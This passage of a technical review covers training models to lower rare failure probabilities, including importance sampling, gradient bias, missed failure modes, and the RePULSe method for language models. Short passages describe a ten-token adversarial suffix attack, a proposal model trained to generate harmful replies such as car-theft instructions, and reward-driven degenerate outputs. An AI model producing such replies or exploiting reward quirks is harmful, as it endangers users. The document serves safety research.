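The second task was to divide money among ten assets to minimise the average loss in the worst 0.001% of cases. The safe and risky starts both divided the money equally and differed only in an auxiliary variable, the loss level above which the penalty applies. With importance sampling and a safe start, all 100 runs came within 5% of the minimum at a step size of 0.1, and 98 did at a step size of 1. Runs with a risky start, plain sampling, or both failed at all six step sizes.

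The last experiment trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units to tell gamma rays from cosmic rays in telescope data. The penalty applied when random noise in the input pushed the wrong class's score above the right one's, and γ was 10⁵. The targets were accuracy above 80% and robustness of at least 99%, where robustness is the share of correct answers that remain correct under the noise.

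The risky start was a network trained on the ordinary loss, which is where most developers would begin. It had 84.5% accuracy and 64.6% robustness. For the safe start, Lam and Meesena changed one bias in that network's last layer so that it gave almost every input the same label. This cut accuracy to 66.5% but raised robustness to 99.2%. They then trained both networks with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients.

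| Optimiser and start | Step sizes that met both targets | Best or closest result (accuracy, robustness) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, risky | none | 79.5%, 98.6% |
| SGD, safe | 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ | 80.5%, 99.2% |
| Adam, risky | 10⁻², 10⁻³ | 80.9%, 99.2% |
| Adam, safe | 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ | 82.8%, 99.1% |

With large step sizes, SGD from the risky start ended at exactly 64.0% accuracy and 100% robustness in every repetition, as a network would if it gave every input the same label. The large steps seem to have overshot into a region that is safe but useless. With smaller steps, SGD from the same start missed the targets by only about half a percentage point, and Adam met them. Lam and Meesena attribute Adam's success to its rescaling, which damps oversized steps.

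The classifier experiment is weak evidence about rare failures, because about 1% of correct answers still failed under noise at the end of training. Lam and Meesena also used plain sampling for the classifier, so the experiment tests the safe start but not combining that start with an efficient estimator. All the experiments penalise an average excess, not a failure probability. The excess changes continuously at the boundary, so its gradient has no missing jump term.

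### Where the theorems stop

The convexity assumption excludes most failure probabilities, although Lam and Meesena list the probability of a rare event among the risks they have in mind. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be convex over all parameter values unless it is constant. In the running example, p curves downwards once θ exceeds 4, and multiplying by γ makes that curvature far too strong for a smooth f to offset. The first theorem may still describe training from a safe start, because the main steps of its proof need convexity only where the loss is at most twice its starting value. In the running example, if training starts near the optimum, that region lies well below θ = 4. But a neural network's loss may not be convex even in that region.

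The theory also covers only light tails, where probabilities fall exponentially, and Lam and Meesena leave heavy tails for separate work. The overshoot should be much milder with heavy tails. If the density of X fell like 1/x⁴ in the tail, the penalty's gradient halfway to the threshold would be only 16 times its value at the optimum, no matter how high the threshold was.

Finally, the second theorem covers only step sizes that the developer fixes in advance and never increases. Practical training often breaks both conditions.

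### Training on log p

Lam and Meesena don't test log p as a loss, but using it would prevent the overshoot in the running example. The derivative of log p is 4.23 at θ = 0, 2.37 at θ = 2 and 0.80 at θ = 4, so no step is very large.

However, f + β log p is a different objective. Its gradient is zero at θ = 0 only if β is 0.24. The penalty's slope at θ = 2 is then 0.56, too small to outweigh f's slope of −1, so training increases θ. Below 0 the penalty's slope outweighs f's and training decreases θ without limit, so θ = 0 has become a maximum. This happens because log p falls by the same amount for every tenfold reduction in p, whether from 10% to 1% or from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰. A more strongly curved f, such as (θ − 2)²/2, would make θ = 0 a minimum again.

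A developer who knows the acceptable failure probability p₀ could instead penalise only the excess over p₀, using the term 2 max(0, log(p/p₀)). If p₀ is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, the minimum is at θ = 0 and the slope stays between 0.6 and 7.5 for θ between 0 and 4. Another option is to train on log p only until θ reaches a safe starting point, then switch to f + γp. From θ = 2, seven gradient steps on log p alone with a learning rate of 0.1 bring θ to about −0.2. Both options require dividing by an estimate of p, which introduces some bias.

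### Clipping large gradients

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. With exact gradients, a limit of 1 and a step size of 0.1, θ goes from 2 to within 0.1 of the optimum in about 19 steps.

Theory supports clipping for convex losses whose curvature grows at most linearly with the length of the gradient. In *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Functions*, Gaash, Levy and Carmon (2025) note that a fixed step size can multiply the number of steps by a factor that grows exponentially with the starting point's distance from the minimum, and prove that a form of clipping avoids this factor. Lam and Meesena's two-parameter problem is in this family because its curvature is at most 4 plus twice the length of the gradient. With exact gradients, clipping should therefore solve it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with λ.

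With noisy gradients, clipping can make the model less safe. Suppose the developer estimates the gradient at the optimum, θ = 0, from batches of 1,000 runs without importance sampling. About 97% of batches contain no failures and give a gradient of −1, from f alone. The rest typically give about +31, so the average is close to zero. Clipping at 1 reduces the +31 to +1, so θ drifts upwards until half of all batches contain a failure, at θ = 0.8. The failure probability there is 22 times as high as at the optimum. With importance sampling, 1,000 runs estimate the penalty's gradient to within about 7%, so clipping rarely applies near the optimum.

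Gaash and colleagues remove the bias by using one sample to decide how much to clip and an independent sample for the direction. In the running example this would stop the drift, but most of the +31 gradients would go unclipped. El Bakkali El Kadi, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *High-Probability Convergence of Clipped SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, prove a convergence guarantee for ordinary clipping, which uses no second sample. They assume a single bound on the noise at all parameter values. This assumption fits a rare-event penalty poorly, because even an efficient estimator's noise grows with the gradient, which is hundreds of times larger at θ = 2 than at θ = 0.

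### Steps that adapt to the loss

Another remedy is to start with tiny steps and lengthen them as the loss falls. Developers often do something similar, called warm-up, at the start of training. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, study losses whose curvature is at most H₀ + H₁(F − F*), where F* is the minimum and H₀ and H₁ are constants. They set the step size to

η = 1/(10H₀ + 20H₁(F − F*)).

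Lam and Meesena's two-parameter problem satisfies the condition with H₀ = 4.8 and H₁ = 4. At λ = 40, the step size would start at about 10⁻¹⁵ and rise to about 0.02 near the optimum. With these constants, Alimisis and colleagues' bound for convex losses gives at most 272,000 steps, whereas a schedule whose step size never increases needs at least 48 million. Their upper bound grows only as λ². Neither paper makes this calculation, but it suggests that the failure in the second theorem comes as much from the restriction on step sizes as from the risky start.

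The rule requires F* and accurate values of F, so the developer would need good estimates of p as well as of its gradient. Alimisis and colleagues extend the theory to noisy gradients only for the case where a single set of parameters minimises the loss on every training example. A penalty that competes with the ordinary loss generally violates this condition. *Armijo Line-search Can Make (Stochastic) Gradient Descent Provably Faster* (2025) analyses a related method, which tries a step and shortens it if the loss doesn't fall enough, so it would also need accurate values of F.

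*Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (Vaswani, Sun and Babanezhad, 2026) proves that Adam, which needs only gradients, converges fast on losses whose curvature grows with the loss. The paper's proofs assume exact gradients, and the fast-convergence result also assumes that the gradient is large whenever the loss is far above its minimum. The running example violates this second assumption on the safe side, where the slope never exceeds 1 in size. For one simple classification loss, the paper also proves that methods whose effective step size never increases are much slower than Adam. These include AdaGrad, which divides by all past gradients, so a large gradient shrinks every later step. In Adam, the influence of an old squared gradient fades, but at the usual setting it halves only about every 700 steps, so a steep start can keep later steps small for a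 long time.

A developer could also keep plain gradient descent and increase γ in stages. In the running example, θ = 2 is the optimum for γ = 18.5. If γ rises tenfold, the slope at the old optimum becomes 9, and a step size of 0.1 moves θ by only 0.9. Three such increases take γ past 7,472. Lam and Meesena don't examine this approach, but it works on the same principle as a safe start, because each stage begins with a model that fails only moderately more often than it would at the next optimum.

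## How biased gradients change the trained model

Lam and Meesena's guarantee for training from a safe start assumes an unbiased gradient estimate. The score formula with importance weights provides one, but a smoothed indicator, a propagated Gaussian and several common shortcuts in importance sampling do not. A bias shifts every step in the same direction, so training converges near a minimum rather than to the minimum itself, according to *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search* (2017). A short calculation gives the distance and direction from the minimum.

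### Only the slope of the error matters

Write the estimated failure probability as p̂(θ) = p(θ) + e(θ), where e is the error. Training then minimises

F̂(θ) = f(θ) + γp̂(θ) = F(θ) + γe(θ).

Let θ* be the minimum of the true loss, so F′(θ*) = 0, and let θ* + Δ be the minimum of the estimated one. Setting the derivative of F̂ to zero there and expanding to first order gives

0 ≈ F″(θ*)Δ + γe′(θ*), so Δ ≈ −γe′(θ*)/F″(θ*).

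With many parameters, the shift is −γH⁻¹∇e, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. If an estimator's gradient isn't the derivative of any loss, the gradient's average error replaces ∇e.

The shift depends on the slope of e, not its size. A constant error therefore does no harm, which is why Wu's propagated estimate could train a network well while understating its accuracy by many percentage points. But the formula multiplies the slope by γ, which is about 1/p, so the slope has to be small compared with p to keep the shift small. The shift is also largest in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

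In the running example with ordinary loss f = θ²/2 and γ = 1/p(0) = 31,574, the penalty equals 1 at θ = 0, where the ordinary loss is lowest. The optimum satisfies θ + γφ(4 − θ) = 0, which gives θ* = −0.501. The failure probability there is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, about a ninth of its value at 0.

An accurate estimate of p can still be useless for training. The fraction of failures in a fixed sample of 3.2 million runs is typically within 10% of p, but its computed slope is 0, so training minimises f alone and stays at θ = 0.

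An estimate that is wrong by a constant factor has the same effect as changing γ by that factor. If p̂ is twice p, the optimum moves from −0.50 to −0.61 and the trained model's failure probability falls by 40%. If p̂ is ten times p, the optimum moves to −0.87 and the failure probability falls by a factor of six. The parameter moves little in both cases because the penalty is steep. A developer who tunes γ until an independent measurement of p looks acceptable would correct this error without noticing it.

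*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) finds that biased training can reach the same accuracy as unbiased training if the bias is no larger than the expected gradient. An estimate of p's gradient that is 50% too long meets this condition when p is the whole loss. When the loss is f + γp, the condition fails at the optimum, because the gradients of the two terms cancel there but the bias in the second term remains.

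*Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) covers AdaGrad and RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, which both rescale their steps. For non-convex losses, the convergence rate after n steps is log n/√n plus a term that depends on the bias at step n. Rescaling the steps therefore doesn't remove the bias, but a developer can steadily reduce it by narrowing the ramp or enlarging the batches during training.

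### Bias that larger batches don't remove

A Gaussian ramp makes the gradient of a rare failure's probability too steep, by an amount that grows like h² for small h, so the trained model should end up safer than it needs to be. The table shows where training on the loss above would end if the averages were exact and smoothing were the only source of error.

| Gradient | Trained θ | True failure probability | True loss F |
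|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.501 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.232 |
| Smoothed, h = 0.1 | −0.516 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.233 |
| Smoothed, h = 0.5 | −0.866 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.393 |
| Smoothed, h = 0.5, γ = 1/p̂(0) | −0.540 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.235 |

With h = 0.1, the formula predicts a shift of −0.015, which matches the exact result. With h = 0.5, training makes the model safer than necessary and raises its ordinary loss to 0.375, three times the 0.126 at the true optimum. The formula predicts the right direction but gives a shift of −0.89 when the actual shift is −0.37, because a first-order expansion doesn't account for how quickly the smoothed penalty weakens as θ falls.

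In the last row, the developer sets γ from the smoothed estimate of p(0), which is 5.5 times too high, instead of from the true value. The error in γ then nearly cancels the error in the gradient. So most of the damage in the third row comes from combining a γ set from the true probability with a gradient computed from the smoothed one.

Training on log p reverses the direction of the bias. Smoothing at h = 0.5 makes the gradient of log p about 20% too small. For the loss θ²/2 + β log p with β = 0.107, the exact optimum is again θ = −0.50, but smoothing moves it to −0.40. The trained model would then fail 1.6 times as often as intended.

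Halving the width h and recomputing the gradient on the same samples tests for this bias with little extra computation. Torii and Novotny show that the bias also scales with h² when there are many inputs, so halving h should cut it to a quarter. Taking four-thirds of the narrow estimate minus one-third of the wide one cancels the leading term of the bias. At θ = 0, the gradient is 7.7% too high with h = 0.1 and 1.9% too high with h = 0.05. The combination is off by only 0.05%, but it is noisier.

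A cruder test is to compare the change in p that the gradient predicts with p itself. With h = 0.5, the gradient predicts that moving θ from 0 to −0.1 will lower p by 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. This is nearly twice the value of p, which is impossible because a probability cannot be negative. The exact gradient predicts a drop of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the actual drop is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* softens the failure test in another way. Its main experiments weight each reply by an exponential that grows as the reward falls, instead of testing whether the reward is below a threshold. The average score under these weights is the exact gradient of the logarithm of the average weight, rather than of log p.

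In the running example, if each run is weighted by exp(4Y), the logarithm of the average weight is 4θ + 8. Its slope is 4 everywhere, reasonably close to the slope of log p, which is 4.23 at θ = 0 and 4.71 at the optimum. With a weight of exp(Y), the slope would be only 1, and most of the gradient would come from ordinary runs with outputs around 1. A developer who weights replies this way has to choose an exponent that puts most of the weight on real failures, and can check this by measuring the share of the total weight that falls on them.

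Moment matching is more dangerous because its error can go in either direction and can't be shrunk by reducing a width. If the running example's output passes through a ReLU before the threshold test, as before, the matched Gaussian gives a derivative of p that is about 14,000 times too small. With the loss θ²/2 + γp̂ and γ = 31,574, training would leave θ within 0.001 of 0, and the model would fail nine times as often as it should.

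Switching to log p causes the opposite error. As θ falls, the ReLU's output is almost always 0, so the matched Gaussian becomes very narrow and log p̂ falls steeply. The threshold is 15 standard deviations away at θ = −1 and 53 at θ = −2. The loss θ²/2 + β log p̂ then has no minimum, so training would push θ down without limit. With an accurate gradient of log p, training would stop at θ = −0.50.

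A developer can catch both errors by estimating p with importance sampling at a few points during training and plotting it beside p̂, on a log scale if the loss uses log p. A constant gap between the curves is harmless, but a gap that changes as θ moves means that e has a slope.

### Dividing by an estimate of p

Other biases come from estimating a ratio, and these do shrink as batches grow. The gradient of log p is the average score of the failing runs. With plain sampling, the natural estimate adds up the scores of the failures in a batch and divides by the number of failures. If a batch has no failures, the estimate is set to 0, which causes a bias.

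Whenever a batch contains failures, their average score is correct on average. A batch of n runs contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected estimate is

[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ∇ log p.

The estimated gradient points in the right direction but is too short. In the running example, it has 3% of the correct length with batches of 1,000 runs, 27% with 10,000 and 96% with 100,000.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same result for the opposite task, in which the rare event is a correct answer and training makes it more common. The paper shows that the estimate is an unbiased gradient of a different objective. Applied to failures, training minimises

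−[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)ⁿ/n],

which is the power series for log p cut off after n terms. Larger batches therefore change what training minimises as well as reducing noise. If p is far below 1/n, the gradient is close to n∇p, so training on log p turns into training on p with a penalty weight proportional to the batch size.

This bias makes the trained model less safe. With the loss θ²/2 + β log p and batches of 10,000 runs, it moves the optimal θ from −0.50 to −0.09, where the model fails more than six times as often as it would at −0.50.

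*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) considers every estimator that multiplies the summed scores by a number depending only on how many of the n runs hit the rare event. The expected gradient is always w(p)∇p, where w is a polynomial in p of degree at most n − 1. The gradient of log p needs w(p) = 1/p, which isn't a polynomial and grows without limit as p shrinks, so no estimator of this kind can be unbiased.

A developer could make w correct at one value of p by scaling up the batches that contain a single failure. In the running example with 1,000 runs per batch, the factor would have to be about 32. This scaling would also add noise, because the noise variance in Zheng's formula grows with the square of such factors.

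A developer can detect the bias by logging the share of empty batches, which directly measures how much of the gradient's length is missing. Sampling until a failure appears and using its score gives an unbiased gradient of log p, but this takes 31,600 plain runs on average. With the proposal centred at 4, half of the samples fail, so only about one in a million batches of 20 is empty.

### Self-normalised weights

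With importance sampling, the developer computes a version of this ratio by dividing the weighted sum of the failures' scores by the sum of their weights. This method, called self-normalised importance sampling, does not require knowing p, and for text it often does not require knowing a normalising constant either. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* trains on such weights and acknowledges that they are biased.

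The bias pulls the estimate towards whatever the proposal tends to produce. If a batch contains one failure, its weight cancels and the estimate is just that failure's score. In the running example with the proposal centred at 4, such a score averages 4.80, and the correct answer is 4.23. With more samples, the weights start to do their job. To first order, the bias is

−E_q[w²(s − s̄)]/(np²),

where w is the weight of a failure (0 for a pass), s its score and s̄ the true average score over failures. In the example this comes to 0.57/n.

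At n = 100, the estimate is therefore 0.14% too high and has noise of 0.9%. An ordinary importance-sampled estimate of ∇p from the same samples has noise of 21%. Self-normalising is much less noisy here because a batch with unusually large weights inflates the numerator and denominator together. For a single step, the reduction in noise outweighs the small bias. If θ stays nearly fixed, however, averaging over about 40 steps brings the noise below the bias.

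The trade-off is worse when the weights vary more. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) quotes a bound of 12κ/n on the bias when the averaged quantity lies between −1 and 1, where κ is the mean square of the weights divided by their squared mean. κ is 5.5 in the running example, but it could run to thousands for long replies from a language model. With κ that large and a hundred replies per prompt, the bound guarantees nothing, and a gradient dominated by one or two replies carries little information about the relative frequency of different failures.

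Cardoso and colleagues reduce the bias without drawing extra samples. Their method works in rounds:

1. Keep one sample from the previous round and add a batch of new ones from the proposal.
2. Compute the self-normalised average over the whole pool.
3. Choose one member of the pool, with probability proportional to its weight, to carry into the next round.
4. Discard the averages from the first few rounds and average the rest.

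After enough rounds, the carried sample follows the target distribution, here the distribution of failures. Pools with a large total weight then occur more often, in exact proportion to that weight, which cancels the division by the total weight. Cardoso and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds if the weights are bounded. In the running example with pools of 32 failing samples, their bound on the bias falls about fourfold per round.

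A simpler correction uses the fact that the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n. A developer can compute the estimate on the full batch and on each half, then take twice the full-batch estimate minus the average of the two half-batch estimates, which cancels the leading term of the bias. A large gap between the full-batch and half-batch estimates, averaged over many steps, is a sign that the bias matters.

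### Reusing samples to fit the proposal

Failures are hard to find, so a developer will want to use each one twice, to improve the proposal and to train the model. The algorithm in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* does this. At each step it draws replies from the proposal, updates the proposal on them, and then uses the same replies to estimate the model's gradient.

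Using the same samples to update the proposal and to compute the estimate adds no bias of its own if each weight is calculated with the density of the proposal that drew the sample. Using the updated proposal's density instead causes bias, because the update raises the density where the failures are, so their weights tend to be too small. For example, if the developer draws samples from the proposal centred at 4, moves its centre to the average failure at 4.23, and divides by the new density, the estimate of p is 2.4% too low, however many samples the developer draws.

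The problem is subtler when a developer pools samples from many past proposals. Adaptive multiple importance sampling, a 2012 method, divides each sample's density under the original distribution by its average density under all the proposals so far. Later proposals depend on earlier samples, so an earlier sample affects its own denominator. Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2012), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, point out that this creates a bias that no theory controlled. If each proposal is a smooth fit to n samples, one sample shifts the fit by roughly 1/n, so we expect a bias of that order, usually downwards. The dependence can build up over many rounds of fitting, though.

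A modified version of adaptive importance sampling fixes this problem by basing each new proposal on only the latest batch, with ordinary weights, and pooling the samples once, at the end. Both the proposal and the final estimate provably converge if the weighted quantities have finite variance and the batch size n grows fast enough for the sum of 1/n over all rounds to be finite. *Enhanced convergence rates of Adaptive Importance Sampling with recycling schemes* (2025) builds on this version and justifies pooling on the grounds that an estimate from the last round alone wastes every earlier sample.

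Their guarantee holds for a fixed distribution, but training changes the distribution of failures at every step. The safest routine is to fit the proposal on one batch and use it only from the next batch on. Each weighted estimate of the gradient of p is then unbiased, conditional on all earlier steps. Old samples can still help to fit the proposal, because errors in the fit make the estimate less efficient but don't bias it.

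### Failures the proposal never samples

All the biases so far are small or detectable with the right test, but missing one kind of failure can cause a large bias that such tests don't detect. Suppose the model in the running example also fails when Y is below −4, and the proposal targets only the upper threshold. The true failure probability is Q(4 − θ) + Q(4 + θ), but every sampled failure belongs to the first term.

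With the loss θ²/2 + γp and the same γ, the true optimum is θ = 0 by symmetry. The training gradient doesn't account for the lower failures, so training ends at θ = −0.50, just as it would without them.

| | θ = 0 | θ = −0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure probability | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| True failure probability | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Estimated loss | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| True loss | 2.0 | 7.6 |

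Training made the model fail almost four times as often, although the developer's plots show failures falling by a factor of nine and the loss by a factor of four. The estimate of p was only a factor of two too low at the start, but the error in its slope caused training to increase failures.

Even so, the estimator meets the usual condition for being unbiased, because a proposal centred at 4 can in principle produce outputs below −4. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment* (2022) also gives this condition.

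The chance of such a miss depends on how the developer fits the proposal. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* minimises a KL divergence averaged over the target distribution of bad replies, which heavily penalises a proposal for leaving any of them out. The reverse divergence, averaged over the proposal, allows the proposal to cover only one kind of failure.

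Lorek and colleagues also use the two-sided event as an example. They show that the first kind of fit matches the mean and covariance of the failures, so the best single Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 4.2. About 34% of its samples fail, half on each side. Estimating p with a 10% relative error takes about 1,750 runs with this Gaussian and 450 with a mixture of two normal distributions centred at −4 and 4. The single Gaussian needs more runs, but the developer doesn't need to know that there are two regions.

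Even a good objective can produce a one-sided fit if the samples used for fitting all come from one side. A proposal already centred at 4 yields weighted failures only above 4, so the fit stays there. A staged search that starts from the original distribution avoids this in the example, because the runs closest to failing in the first stage lie on both sides.

The language-model paper also describes a feedback loop. If all the replies drawn for a prompt are identical, self-normalising gives them a total weight of 1 regardless of how likely they are under the target. A straightforward fit then raises the proposal's probability of that reply, which makes identical replies more likely in the next batch. The training loss the paper adopts subtracts a second average, which cancels the first when all the replies are identical, so the proposal doesn't change.

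The most dependable check is to run the trained model without the proposal. At θ = −0.50, a batch of 10,000 plain runs has a 91% chance of containing a failure, whereas the estimated probability implies a 3% chance. Before training, the same batch had only a 27% chance of containing a failure below −4. Training made the missed failures more common, and so easier to find. This also helps when plain runs are mixed into the proposal. If they make up a tenth of the samples, a missed failure turns up about once in 43,000 samples at θ = −0.50, seven times as often as before training.

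The check catches only failures that have become fairly common. If training raised the probability of one kind of hidden failure from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸, that failure would be 10,000 times more likely, but 10,000 plain runs would still almost certainly not produce it.

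## What happened when models were trained on these gradients

Wu's small recurrent networks and Lam and Meesena's classifier both improved when trained on a failure gradient, but their failures were common. Wu's smallest network failed on 16% of inputs, and the classifier failed on about 1%. To test the method convincingly on rare failures, experimenters would need to use a model that rarely fails, know how often it actually fails after training, and give simpler training the same budget.

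### A language model trained against its worst replies

RePULSe is the training method from *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, which Stephen Zhao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Its loss has two parts. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a second network, the reward model, scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The second part draws replies from a target distribution σ that favours low scores, and lowers their log probability. For each prompt, the gradient of the whole loss is

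−∇E[r] + α E_σ[∇ log π(y; θ)],

where r is the reward and α sets the weight of the second part.

One of the two targets Zhao and colleagues consider is the model's own distribution restricted to replies whose reward is below a threshold. If those replies count as failures, this target σ is exactly the distribution of failing replies. The average score over failures is ∇ log p, so the second part is α∇ log p.

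Each prompt has its own failure probability p, and the training loss is the average of log p over prompts. Halving a p of 10⁻⁹ on one prompt therefore lowers the loss as much as halving a p of 10⁻³ on another, although only the second would noticeably change how often a deployed model fails.

The other target multiplies the model's probability for each reply by exp(−βr). The second part is then the gradient of log E[exp(−βr)], a smooth substitute for log p. Zhao and colleagues used this target in their main experiments because the threshold did worse in limited tests. They suggest that the threshold gives no signal when none of the sampled replies fails, whereas the exponential always gives the worst replies the most weight.

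The exponential is steep at the values of β that usually worked best, between 5 and 30. With β = 10, a reply that scores one point lower gets 22,000 times the weight. RePULSe drew four or five replies per prompt in its larger experiments. Early in training, before the proposal has adapted, nearly all the weight therefore falls on the lowest-scoring reply, even if that reply is acceptable.

RePULSe trains a separate language model, the proposal, to sample from the target. The proposal can start as a copy of the main model. The target changes with the main model, so training keeps steering the proposal toward failures that the current model still produces. A fixed target based on the original model performed worse.

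Zhao and colleagues first tried a different second part, which applied reinforcement learning to the bad replies with their average reward as the baseline. This raised the probability of bad replies with rewards above that average, and the model soon learned to produce them. Lowering the probability of every sampled bad reply avoids this problem.

### A test with exact probabilities

The first experiment is small enough that p can be computed exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A completion failed if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. One pass through the model gives the probability that the first token is listed. About 50,000 more passes, one for each unlisted first token, give the probability that the second token is listed.

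The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and all the methods drew the same number of samples. Standard reinforcement learning reduced p quickly at first but then made little further progress, because the model had almost stopped producing the replies it needed to learn from. Under RePULSe, p kept falling and ended much lower. The average reward was nearly identical for all methods.

That average is a poor measure of whether the replies were still useful. Near the end of training, typical replies from the RePULSe model were "member member" and "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the classifier and to the lack of any term that preserves fluency. When they added a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, typical replies included "good man" and "college professor". RePULSe's average return, the reward minus this penalty, was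 similar to that of reinforcement learning with extra punishment for low rewards, and RePULSe still reached a lower p.

### Larger models and equal sample budgets

The other two experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial, and tested the models on prompts held out from training.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
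| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| A reply fails if its reward is below | −5 | −7 |
| Approximate failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Test replies per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training repetitions | 10 | 5 |

The failure rates in the table are inferred. Zhao and colleagues also report the average return of the worst 0.01% and 0.3% of replies, percentages they chose so that the rewards would be similar to those of the failing replies.

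The experiments compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, a version of standard reinforcement learning that punishes low rewards more heavily, and a version of RePULSe that uses the main model as its own proposal. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, one from the main model and one from the proposal model. To equalise the total number of samples, the other methods made four passes over the prompts and RePULSe made two, so RePULSe updated the main model half as many times.

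RePULSe had a better trade-off between average return and failures with both models. The advantage appeared only at low failure probabilities for the smaller model. It was larger when all methods made the same number of updates.

The comparison between RePULSe and the self-proposal version is the most informative, because the two have the same gradient on average but differ in which replies they sample. RePULSe's advantage therefore supports the main argument for importance sampling.

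The penalty for moving away from the original model helps to explain where the gains come from. Under the ordinary objective, the best possible model gives each reply its original probability times exp(r/c), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where r is the reply's score and c is the weight of the penalty. For the smaller model c was 0.2, so a reply scoring −5 would become e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times rarer relative to one scoring 5. This optimum already almost eliminates failures on any prompt that has good replies. The remaining failures therefore suggest that training hadn't reached it, even though the average return had nearly stopped improving.

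For the larger model, c was 2, and the same calculation for replies scoring −7 and 7 gives a factor of only about 1,100. With a factor this small, the ordinary objective still allows some failures, and avoiding them lowers the average return somewhat.

Nobody knows the true failure probability of these models. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 50,000 replies contains about five failures, so the estimated rate has a relative error of 45% for one trained model and 14% for ten together. The reward model that supplied the training signal also decided which replies failed. Zhao and colleagues chose strict thresholds after reading examples, so most replies that counted as failures were very bad, but the tests missed other undesirable replies.

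Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with an algorithm that searches for a ten-token string that elicits a harmful reply when added to a prompt. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 replies was harmful. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts.

### What could stop RePULSe from scaling

RePULSe's advantage depends on the main model being almost fully trained. With weaker penalties, training takes longer to converge, and extra updates to the main model help more. In those tests, two passes of RePULSe could still beat two passes of the other methods, but did much worse than four passes of those methods. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to outperform the other methods if training runs long enough.

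They also expect the proposal to have more trouble with a model that is already safe, because it would find few failures to learn from (the cold-start problem again). In tests by Angell and colleagues, harmful replies to some queries appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, so a handful of replies per prompt would almost never include one.

Lowering the probability of rare replies can also make a model's output less varied. *SPS* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning for language models, argues that pushing down low-probability sequences concentrates probability on the most likely ones. Language models compute probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling scores called logits. In a simplified model that chooses among whole replies, a gradient step that lowers log p raises the logit of each passing reply in proportion to that reply's current probability, so the most likely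 passing replies get the largest increases.

Suppose two passing replies have probabilities of about 90% and 10%, and a failing reply has probability 10⁻⁶. One step of size 1 on log p raises the first two logits by 0.9 and 0.1, which cuts the second reply's probability from 10% to 4.8%. A step on p would be a million times smaller and would hardly change that probability. With log p, this side effect doesn't shrink as the failure gets rarer, though the penalty for moving away from the original model works against it.

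The proposal is also hazardous because RePULSe trains it to produce harmful replies. Near the end of training, the 1B proposal gave instructions for stealing a car. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable proposal could do serious harm if someone leaked or stole it.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues find rare replies without training a proposal. They sample only from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial replies that look more likely to end in failure. They use the method to estimate probabilities, but it could in principle also supply RePULSe's second part, because the gradient of log p needs only a correctly weighted sample of failures.

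### Training on the error of a forecast

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes estimating the probability of a particular rare event from anticipating when rare failures will emerge at scale. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) train for the second purpose. Their loss measures how badly a small test predicts a model's worst failures in a much larger deployment.

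The work starts from a forecasting method that Erik Jones and colleagues published in 2025. The method gives each test input a risk score, such as a transformed probability of a harmful reply. For each of the ten highest scores, it plots the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least that high. It then fits a straight line to these points and extends it to the size of the deployment.

In the running example, 1% of runs exceed 2.33 and 0.1% exceed 3.09. A line through these two points predicts that one run in 31,600 will exceed 4.24, but the true threshold is 4. The forecast is too high because a Gaussian tail falls faster than the line. The dangerous error is a forecast that is too low, which happens when the test lacks a rare and unusually risky kind of input that appears in deployment.

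The forecastability loss is a weighted sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores for the riskiest deployment inputs. The scores vary smoothly with the parameters, so backpropagation can differentiate both the fitted line and the actual scores. The loss therefore avoids the jump in the failure indicator, but its gradient isn't the gradient of p.

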